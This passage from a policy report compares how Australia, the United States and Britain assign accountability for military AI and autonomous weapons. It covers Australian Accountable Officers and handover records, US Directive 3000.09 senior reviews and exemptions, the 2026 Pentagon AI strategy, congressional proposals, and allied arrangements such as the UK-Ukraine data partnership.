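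**From acquisition to service.** A contractor rebuilds the software and retrains its vehicle detector. The sponsor should pass on the new test results, the control model for each function, the training operators need, and the legal advice on when the weapon needs a review. The handover should keep the limit of eight drones per operator unless new trials have changed it. The sponsor can pass on only what the contractor has supplied, which is one reason for states to publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI, as SIPRI researchers Goussac and Boulanin advise. The new Accountable Officer, a capability manager, then gives unit commanders written authority to choose search areas, but not to assign more drones to each operator.

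A year later, an operator controlling twelve drones misses a warning about a civilian bus, and one of the drones hits it. If the sponsor's file left out the limit of eight, the sponsor has to explain the omission. If the capability manager received the limit but never put it in the training course, the manager has to explain that. If the unit commander knew the limit and ignored it, the written delegation shows that the commander had no authority to do so. Without these documents, all three could claim that nobody had told them.

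When a system moves from service to disposal, the capability manager should hand over the incident reports, including the one about the bus, and a list of everyone who holds a copy of the software. Scrapping the drones does not delete the detector, and another project may reuse it. Someone also has to keep the operating logs, because the department's life cycle includes a "post-impact review" after decommissioning.

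Documentation requirements are weaker between handovers. If the capability manager installs a new detector while the system is in service, the post does not change hands, so the rule on transfers does not require a new record. The department does require continuing assurance, and a careful officer would update the file anyway. Stages can also overlap. If the old detector is in use while engineers develop its replacement, two Accountable Officers might answer for different versions of the same system. The settings do not specify how to divide the work between them.

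### Why the post changes hands

Changing the official lets Defence assign each stage to someone with the power to fix its problems. A design authority can change the prototype but has little influence over how a brigade trains its operators a decade later. A capability manager, who can improve that training, cannot go back and repeat the early trials. A single official who answered for the drones throughout their life would be easier to identify, but would spend years answering for things they could not control.

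The Australian rules also make it harder to get rid of a problem by handing it over. The sponsor in the example remains accountable for leaving out the limit of eight, even after moving to another job, and so has a personal reason to pass the limit on. A general cannot escape accountability by delegating the system to a major. On paper, at least, a current official always answers for the system, and earlier officials still answer for what they did.

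Whether this makes officials more careful depends on what happens to those who fail. The settings include no specific penalty for a missing record or a poor decision about risk, so Defence would have to rely on its existing disciplinary and employment rules.

Personal accountability could also make officials too cautious. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) makes this argument about electronic warfare systems that jam enemy drones and learn from each encounter, so their behaviour may change by the hour. The settings require the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable, which the author considers unachievable for such a jammer. Officials who had to answer for equipment whose behaviour they could not predict would sensibly avoid fielding it. The author, whose company works on this technology, would judge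 officials by the quality of testing and human supervision instead.

The problem is real, and it also affects handovers, because a written list of a system's limits soon goes out of date if the system keeps learning. But the settings may be more flexible than the author suggests. They require controls in proportion to the likely consequences, so Defence could apply lighter controls to a jammer than to a weapon. The department has also not defined "traceable", which might mean keeping a reliable log of inputs and outputs without explaining every calculation in between. The author does accept the strict standard for AI used in lethal targeting.

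### Who holds the post during an operation

The department's examples of Accountable Officers do not include an operational commander. They do not rule one out, but they fit peacetime equipment management much better than war. The capability managers for most fighting equipment are the heads of the Navy, Army and Air Force, who prepare forces for operations. The Chief of Joint Operations usually commands those forces once they deploy.

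One possibility is that the capability manager keeps the post throughout. The system would then have a stable owner who could compare its performance across deployments, and the rule on delegation seems to suit this arrangement. But the head of the Army would then be accountable for the outcomes of AI used in an operation somebody else commanded. It is also unclear how a service chief could delegate through an operation's chain of command without being part of it.

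Alternatively, the post could pass to the deployed commander. This would put the post much closer to the decisions that matter, and the commander would have to read and accept the system's limits before using it. But each deployment would need a documented transfer at its start and end, perhaps for dozens of systems, and the commander may have little technical help.

In both cases, the commander who orders a strike remains accountable for that decision, but accountability for the system is uncertain. For example, if the enemy jams the drones' radio link, the local commander might want the drones to choose their own search routes until the link returns. That would change the control model, and the Accountable Officer is responsible for choosing a suitable one. If that officer is in Canberra, the commander needs either a quick answer or a written delegation that already covers the situation.

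The question is harder when the software belongs to an ally. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion forum, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike. A partner country's AI has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, and the Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. No procedure covers this situation, so the commander invents one. The strike goes well, but the commander keeps thinking about it for six months. The article's main criticism is that the March policy does not define the standard that such a commander must meet.

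The settings apply to AI "for use by Defence", which seems to include tools borrowed from allies. But no Australian official oversaw this tool's research and acquisition, so the commander may have no Australian handover file. An Accountable Officer could still obtain test results from the ally before deployment and record whatever the ally withheld.

### Turning the policy into practice

Soon after the policy's release, The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) called it "thin on implementation, compliance, monitoring, resourcing, or reporting". The article pointed out that the policy gives little detail on how the three services will carry it out. The policy names testing as a key control but does not explain how Defence will test AI that may behave unpredictably in combat. The article compared the policy unfavourably with American and British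 policies, which have more detailed implementation plans.

It did welcome the commitment to legal review of AI in weapon systems, which few states have made. But that commitment may not cover all targeting software. Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* classes programs that assemble a picture of possible targets as targeting support rather than weapon systems. The Cove's article calls for Defence to set a rule for repeating the review when the model inside a decision-support system is updated, retrained or replaced. The settings do not specify which changes should prompt another review.

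A short policy is useful as a starting point because its broad rules can cover both a personnel chatbot and an armed drone without a separate chapter for each, and they may last longer as the technology changes. The department also plans to adapt its existing controls before adding new ones where necessary. But an officer who takes over a targeting system next week needs to know what counts as a sufficient test and which form to sign.

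No detailed public guidance appears to have followed. In April 2026, the Australian Department of Defence's *Artificial intelligence* page listed the policy settings as its only resource. In June, The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) reported that the rules for using AI under operational pressure were "still being written" while AI spread across almost every line of the defence budget. The Cove's article also says the relevant military doctrine is under review. Defence may have internal instructions, but outsiders cannot tell whether these fill the gaps.

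The department does not seem to have answered its critics directly. The closest thing to a reply came in August 2026, when two senior Defence officials, Paul Robards and Andrew Seedhouse, spoke on a podcast. According to Veñegas, in *From hardware to algorithms*, they said officers remain personally accountable for all decisions and that AI should present options that people can trace back to the source data. They also described keeping business systems in isolated test environments until Defence has vetted them, and running experimental ones on ranges with physical limits. This gives some idea of how Defence controls AI before it enters service, but Veñegas's summary does not cover who holds the post in an operation or how Defence would check the handover papers.

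Under the Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy, Australia's civilian agencies appoint an accountable owner for each use of AI that the policy covers and enter that use in an internal register. A similar register could help Defence, but the defence settings do not require one, and the first version of the civilian policy exempted Defence (Brookes, *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, 2024). To find out who answers for a system today, an investigator may have to find the latest transfer record. If somebody failed to write one, the previous officer will still be listed in the file.

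## Senior approval of autonomous weapons in the United States

The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, is narrower than the British and Australian ones. It covers only weapons, and its strictest requirement, the senior review, applies only to some weapons that can select their own targets.

The Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, that version aimed to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. These are attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, and the term includes unacceptable harm to nearby civilians. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

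The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that American policy does. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders can read the rules but have little idea how the approvers apply them. Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War, and its newer documents call the same officials under secretaries of war.

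### Who approves, and on what evidence

Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. For approval before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. All three officials must agree at each stage.

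Formal development starts after early design work, at a fixed milestone for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. Fielding means making the weapon, including any prototype, available for operational use. A weapon that troops will fight with therefore needs the second approval even if the service calls it a demonstration model.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
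|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine let them exercise it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks for input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use |
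| Testing | Adequate plans | Results from realistic conditions; proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders can learn what the system can and cannot do |
| AI ethics | Plans to follow the department's principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The first review mostly covers designs and plans, when changes are still fairly easy to make. The second relies much more on test results. Neither has a numerical pass mark. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this is not the lowest possible risk. The approvers have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

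A working group supports the senior officials who review autonomous weapons. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. It also advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when they ask.

### Exemptions, changes and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode;
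- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and that engage equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, for example, fits the second exemption when it intercepts missiles aimed at a base. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards on testing, human judgment and legal review. Acquisition rules must also require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt.

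Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over an area and attacks enemy air-defence radars. An operator chooses the area and the type of radar, and the drone chooses which radars to hit. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a type of tank or radar does not. The operator has therefore not selected a specific target group, which makes the drone autonomous. It needs the senior review because it is neither defensive nor non-lethal.

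Two years later, the Army wants the drone to attack fuel trucks as well. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before and put it outside the original approval. Fuel trucks are a new kind of target, and civilians drive very similar ones, so the proposal should go back to the approvers before development and again before fielding.

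Gradual changes are harder to classify. If engineers retrain the radar detector every month, no single update may differ substantially from the one before, but after a year the drone may behave quite differently from the version the officials approved. The comparison is supposed to be with the approved version, which helps reveal gradual change, but only if someone keeps making it. The directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the drone must monitor for changes that require more testing, but more testing does not automatically lead to a new senior review.

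In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not let the waiver cover its other requirements, so the Army would still have to test the drone and get a legal review. But the directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency is over.

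### Human judgment and the commander

All weapons under the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the type of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon.

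The judgment can come well before the attack. In the radar example, a commander might check that the area contains no civilian airport, choose a time and launch the drone, without approving any individual strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) states in a separate note that the standard does not require a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, a defence official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing current practice, but the directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service, because it provides a way to approve weapons that work with no human in the loop.

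In a letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. The group wants a human operator to approve every target, with enough time and information for genuine judgment. This requirement would seriously hinder missile defence, where waiting for approval might let the missile through. A flexible standard avoids this problem but gives an investigator very little to judge a commander's conduct against.

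Anyone who authorises or directs the use of an autonomous weapon, or operates one, must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators have the necessary training. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. They must also get senior approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

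If a commander sends the radar drone over a city when its approval covers only open desert, the commander has clearly broken the directive. If the drone stays within its approved limits but destroys an airport's radar because of a flaw the tests missed, the service and the approvers have more to explain. No single official has to answer for the drone throughout its life. In Australia, an Accountable Officer would answer for one stage of it. The service monitors the weapon, but the three approvers have no specific duty to review it again unless someone submits a changed version.

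### Software that recommends targets

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the senior review, and the text leads to this result by two routes.

The directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems". This exclusion would normally cover a program that runs in a headquarters, sorts drone video and sends a list of possible targets to the staff, so none of the directive's requirements would apply to it, including those on testing and human judgment. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the department's dictionary, and it may be arguable whether software that connects closely to a launcher meets that definition.

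If the software does count as part of a weapon system, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies. Their definition expressly includes systems that find and identify potential targets, alert operators to them and prioritise selected ones, "provided that operator control is retained" over the decision to select targets. The weapon would need testing and a legal review, but not the approval of the three officials.

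Targeting software is part of an autonomous weapon if the operator does not choose the individual targets. This happens when the software sends targets directly to a weapon that fires without waiting for a person, or when the operator approves only a general class, such as all trucks in a valley, and the system picks the trucks.

The difficult case is an operator who has ten seconds to approve each target and accepts nearly all of them. On paper, the operator still controls the decision. The directive sets no minimum time for approval and does not specify what information the operator must have. A lawyer could argue that such control is fictional, but the definition offers little support for that argument. The requirement for senior review therefore depends on whether a person formally selects the target, regardless of how much the software influenced the selection.

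### The office for AI policy

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) is the closest American equivalent to an owner of targeting software. The post's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), makes the CDAO the senior official with primary policy oversight of "algorithmic warfare" and of the department's wider use of data and AI. The CDAO leads policy on AI assurance and on applying the department's ethical principles, develops ways to test AI, and can issue department-wide instructions and obtain reports from other offices.

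Like a British RAISO, the CDAO covers AI across an organisation. But the charter does not require the CDAO to make sure every project has adequate assurance, or to approve a targeting tool before troops use it. Under Directive 3000.09, the CDAO monitors AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, advises the Secretary and has a representative on the working group, but has no vote in the senior review.

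The charter also makes the CDAO the main official responsible for "accelerating the adoption" of AI. With the two jobs combined, safety advice comes from people who understand the technology and have influence over projects, but an officer under pressure to deliver quickly sets much of the policy on how carefully to check the technology.

Under the 2024 charter, the CDAO reports directly to the Secretary of Defense. The January 2026 AI strategy suggests that the research under secretary now oversees the office more closely. The CDAO must send monthly progress reports to that official and the Deputy Secretary, and the research under secretary settles disputes when another office refuses the CDAO's request for data. The strategy does not state whether the CDAO still formally reports to the Secretary.

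### The case for a few top approvers

The United States reserves senior review for weapons that can attack without a person choosing the target. Senior officials have little time, and if they had to approve every AI project, they would probably sign quickly instead of deciding carefully. The under secretary for policy can consider how a weapon might affect relations with allies, while the vice chairman can judge whether troops will be able to use it as planned. Because the same posts approve every such weapon, the officials can compare a new proposal with earlier ones.

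The American trigger for senior review is also harder to manipulate than the British one. A British team estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and an optimistic estimate can keep a project from being reviewed at the top of the ministry. The American trigger depends on what the weapon can do and how the department intends to use it, so a team cannot avoid senior review by claiming that its safeguards work well. The drawback is that a fairly safe autonomous weapon may need three senior signatures when a much riskier targeting program needs none.

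Responsibility for each use then stays with the people who can see the situation. A commander may know that a school has opened next to a radar, which the approvers in Washington cannot know. The official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI takes the same approach. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

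This answer works well for a weapon that behaves as its commander expects, but less well when the important choices were made earlier. Jovana Davidovic, a professor of military ethics quoted by Small Wars Journal, argues that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. Senior reviewers are supposed to examine those decisions before a commander inherits them. The directive provides no such review for software that only recommends targets, so the commander bears more of the responsibility with less help.

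### The 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). Its central aim is speed. Staff must treat delay as a greater danger than AI that does not behave entirely as intended, and must remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. Another goal is to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

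The strategy also changes what the department means by "Responsible AI". Under the department's 2020 principles, the term covered human responsibility, bias, traceability, reliability and the ability to switch systems off. The strategy's section on the term instead calls for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

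Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles or mention Directive 3000.09, but the strategy requires the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. The senior approvers must check that a weapon is consistent with the principles and the department's earlier responsible-AI strategy. If the CDAO rewrites the guidance on how to meet them, that check could change without any amendment to the directive.

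The research under secretary has set up a new "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on a plain reading the board might be able to waive parts of it. However, the directive allows only the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review, and the strategy does not resolve this conflict.

The strategy does create some owners. Each of its seven priority projects has a single accountable leader, and every service chief and combatant commander must name an AI Integration Lead. One project, Agent Network, develops AI for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. These leaders look somewhat like British and Australian owners, but the monthly reports on their projects must focus on how quickly they deploy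 and update systems. The strategy gives them no specific duty to accept a system's risks or record its limits.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI and shifted the emphasis from cautious governance to fast adoption, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

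In a letter to Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A rewrite need not do any of those things. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions while keeping the basic approach. An update could clarify when targeting software becomes part of a weapon.

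The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the public rule. The department has to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the rule, but that notice does not have to be public.

### New authorities over unmanned systems

On 29 June, Hegseth created a post to speed up the buying of drones and other unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the portfolio manager authority over smaller drones, most unmanned boats and ground vehicles, defences against drones, and the AI and swarming software that unmanned systems use. The manager does not control the largest acquisition programmes.

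The manager decides when programmes in the portfolio may pass their main acquisition milestones, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and can direct changes to budgets. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. Britain's directive requires a halt in dangerous cases but does not specify who orders it. The American manager may be unable to stop the use of a drone already in combat, however, because the manager's authority to direct other organisations does not extend to "the operational employment of military forces".

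The senior review still applies. The June memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, and it leaves the under secretary for policy in charge of policy. An autonomous drone that is not exempt would therefore need both the manager's decision and the approvals under the directive.

But the new structure could make those approvals less independent. On acquisition matters for unmanned systems, the manager ranks above everyone except the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. The acquisition under secretary must support the manager's work and also decide, as an approver, whether a drone is fit for fielding. Three of the four approvers, all except the policy under secretary, sit on a board that gives the manager direction. The Deputy Secretary, who can waive the review, chairs the board. Serving on it may help the three approvers know the programmes better, but may also make it harder for them to reject a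 weapon they have spent a year trying to deliver.

When the post was announced, the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop whether the post had an interim director. In August, the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) announced a separate manager for the Navy's robotic systems, who is supposed to work alongside the department-wide one.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has no comparable authority yet. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command.

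The most recent account, Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2 December 2026), described plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The Pentagon wants this one to have acquisition and other powers like those of an armed service. According to the memo, the Secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

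If the plan succeeds, the new commander would have the duties that the current directive gives combatant commanders. If the command also developed weapons, someone would need to submit them for senior review. The directive already gives this duty to the head of Special Operations Command, which develops some of its own equipment, but it predates the plan for the new command.

### What Congress has enacted

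Congress has made the department report on its autonomous weapons policy, but it has not put the senior review into law. The Congressional Research Service lists three provisions in the yearly defence acts:

- **Fiscal year 2024:** the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons.
- **Fiscal year 2025:** the Secretary must report every year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
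- **Fiscal year 2026:** the department must notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

The 2026 act also requires a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These measures cover more than weapons, but they do not add a requirement for senior approval of targeting software.

Proposals for the 2027 defence act go further. On 4 June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, and six days later the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of it in its draft of the act. Liang reports that the committee's draft would write the existing review process into law and require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic. It would also prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch a nuclear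 weapon. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that it would create a central repository for incident reports.

The Senate draft would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but deals more directly with targeting software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a requirement for guidelines on AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. The guidelines would cover programs that the senior review misses, but would not necessarily require senior approval for those programs.

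The House bill also lacks the Senate's language on a drone command, and Federal Budget IQ expected negotiators from the two chambers to resolve the difference. Neither committee's proposals on autonomous weapons appear to have become law by early December 2026. The senior review therefore still depends on a directive that the department can change on its own and that the president has told it to rewrite.

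## How the national roles fit together among allies

Britain assigns accountability for military AI by organisation, Australia by individual capability, and the United States by approval decision.

| | Britain | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | A Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) in each main defence organisation | An Accountable Officer for each AI capability | Three senior officials at each review |
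| What they own | AI governance and assurance across the organisation | The capability at its present stage of life | The decision to approve certain autonomous weapons |
| What they must sign or accept | The risk of AI that arrives from another organisation; the executive board also issues a yearly assurance statement | The system's risks, limits and controls, with a record of each handover and delegation | Approval before formal development and again before fielding |
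| Who can stop use | Unsafe AI must stop, but the directive does not specify who orders it | Not specified | Commanders, for weapons in use; a portfolio manager can halt the fielding of unmanned systems |
| Who reviews | An approver set by the level of risk; the Second Permanent Secretary receives the yearly statement | The Defence AI Centre develops ways to check compliance; outside bodies oversee the department | The senior approvers, who review a weapon again if it changes substantially |
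| Is target-recommending software covered? | Yes, with approval according to risk | Yes, although the legal review of weapons may not apply | No senior review; outside the directive altogether if it is not part of a weapon system |

These roles do not match exactly across countries, which can make it harder for one ally to get information from another. An Australian Accountable Officer who wants to know the limits of a British targeting tool could contact the RAISO, but the RAISO is mainly responsible for the process and may have to find the risk owner who knows the tool. If the tool is American and only recommends targets, there may be no senior official who has approved it. The officer might instead have to ask the head of the project or the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI policy chief.

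The American offices that allies deal with are also changing. In *Under new management*, Williams (2026) reported on the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, and Vincent reported on the deadlines for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence act would create a robotics and autonomous systems command responsible for doctrine and interoperability (how well forces and equipment work together). An ally that makes an arrangement with one of these offices may find another in charge a year later.

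### Countries with principles but no clear owner

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) lists France and Japan alongside the United States and Britain as countries with national principles for military AI. It is unclear whether France or Japan has given a senior official duties like those of a RAISO or an Accountable Officer. The same is true of Canada and the Netherlands, whose defence ministries helped pay for the study.

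A state may have given someone the job even if outsiders cannot tell who holds it. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states carry out their commitments on responsible AI when they buy systems quickly. A ministry may have assigned the work in an internal order, but an ally that cannot see the order would not know whom to call.

### NATO's principles and review board

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use. The principle on responsibility and accountability calls for appropriate judgment and care in developing and using AI, with clear human responsibility. The principle on explainability and traceability calls for AI that people can understand and review, and for verification and validation by NATO, individual members or both.

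Neither principle specifies a post, a rank or a signature. Two allies could therefore both comply but assign the work to very different people and keep records the other cannot easily use. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's, but calls the details of ethical and technical interoperability "a live discussion". Australia is not a NATO member, so the alliance's principles do not bind it.

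NATO defence ministers agreed in October 2022 to set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which helps members put the principles into practice. The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO planned to finish by the end of that year. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard and the board's work on good risk management as under development. It is not clear whether NATO has since completed the standard.

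A common standard could save allies a lot of duplicated work. If a Norwegian laboratory had tested a detector to that standard, a British team would know what the tests covered and could concentrate on the conditions they left out. But each country would still have to decide for itself whether to accept the risk of using a certified detector, because the risk depends on where and how that country uses it.

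### Senior officials in the wider declarations

The Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and Britain and Australia endorsed, calls on states to ensure that senior officials oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications". These applications include more than weapons, and software that recommends people or buildings for attack easily fits the description.

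The American senior review is much narrower. This does not necessarily contradict the declaration, which is not legally binding and requires oversight rather than formal approval. The United States could argue that the CDAO and the commanders who use the software provide that oversight. But an ally cannot infer from the declaration that a senior American has examined a particular targeting program.

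The declaration also calls for methods, data sources and documentation that each state's own defence personnel can audit. It does not require a state to share those records with its allies, although an ally may need them to check the same system.

The 2024 Blueprint for Action, from the second REAIM summit on military AI, in Seoul, deals less directly with senior officials. Under the Blueprint, people remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. Relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI systems, but governments can decide which personnel are relevant.

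The Australian Department of Defence states that its policy settings implement the Political Declaration, the Blueprint and the 2023 REAIM Call to Action. None of these broadly worded documents required Australia to create Accountable Officers, but the role gives it a concrete way to carry them out.

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the first REAIM summit. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), recommends that states build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development. The British, Dutch and Spanish defence ministries were among those that commented on drafts, but the commissioners alone are responsible for the recommendations.

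Agreement was harder to reach at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. Britain endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. The document encourages clear chains of command and, where security allows, the exchange of information about national oversight. That exchange would help allies identify each other's accountable owners, but the United States, one of the main suppliers of military AI, has not signed up to it.

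### Britain's rules for foreign and shared AI

Britain has the most explicit rules of the three countries on AI that crosses borders. When British forces use foreign AI or data, the RAISO must be satisfied that the AI or data meets British policy. The UK Ministry of Defence applies this rule even if Britain trains the model further, and lets RAISOs delegate the check to people at local level. The check includes an AI ethics assurance statement, but the directive does not specify whether the foreign supplier or the British organisation must write it.

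The rule for sharing British AI is weaker. The RAISO "should" be satisfied that the ally's use would follow British policy, so the check is only recommended, and the RAISO needs to be satisfied only "as far as possible". The rule applies both to exports and to AI that Britain shares within a coalition.

There are good reasons for the difference. Britain can decide how its own troops use a foreign tool, but a sovereign ally may change its plans after receiving a British one, so a RAISO cannot honestly guarantee what that ally's officers will do. A stricter rule might also prevent Britain from sharing software that would make an ally's attacks more accurate.

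Britain has the most influence just before it hands over the tool. At that point the RAISO could find out how the ally plans to use it, supply the test results, and ask the ally to accept written limits on its use and to report failures. Part 1 does not specifically require any of these steps for foreign transfers, although the unpublished guidance may recommend some of them.

AI supplied from abroad can be hard to check because the supplier may refuse to reveal its training data or how its model works. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that security or intellectual property can justify withholding information, and recommends finding another way to understand the system well enough. For example, a British team could run an American model on its own test images. This would measure the model's performance on those images, but could miss a weakness that appears only in conditions the team did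 not think to include.

It may also be hard for a RAISO to reject an important American system. Cole and Wilkinson point out that Britain relies on American technology and will continue to do so. They also describe worries in Westminster that the United States might have a "kill switch" to disable equipment that British forces depend on. If it does, the United States may have more practical power to stop a British targeting tool than any official named in the British directive.

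The American directive makes the under secretary of defense for policy responsible for approving the Department of Defense's position on sales and transfers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to other countries, under existing rules on technology security and the release of information to foreign governments. It does not require the buyer to name an owner or keep to the uses that American officials approved. It also does not cover transfers of targeting software that is not part of a weapon system.

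Australia has no separate rule for foreign AI. Its settings require a clear chain of custody and responsibility for AI "within Defence". That chain should identify an Australian official once the department has the system, but it does not extend to the foreign laboratory that built it.

### The 2026 agreements with Ukraine and the United States

Britain signed an AI partnership with Ukraine on 24 August 2026. It gives British researchers access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI. The Jerusalem Post describes a dataset of 5 million labelled battlefield images, mostly from Ukraine's DELTA combat system. The UK government (2026) also promised British start-ups and engineers access to insights from the platform. A joint "AI cell" will bring together engineers, academics, military specialists and businesses, according to Army Technology (2026).

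Three days after the signing, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source had confirmed Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine includes "joint assurance" in its plans for cooperation but does not define it. The phrase might mean that British and Ukrainian engineers test a model together, that Britain accepts Ukrainian test results, or that each country carries out its own checks and they exchange the paperwork. Each arrangement would assign responsibility for a model's failure very differently.

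The declaration also provides for "senior Defence leads" to drive delivery, but it does not name them or give them a specific duty to accept a model's risks. It is not legally binding, and further arrangements were due within a few months, which could settle these questions. In the meantime, the British directive requires a RAISO to be satisfied that the Ukrainian data meet British policy.

Checking the labels on 5 million images is demanding. Suppose a British team picks 1,000 images at random and finds 20 with wrong labels. The error rate is probably around 2%, or about 100,000 wrong labels in the full dataset. The team could then decide whether a model trained on that dataset would still be good enough.

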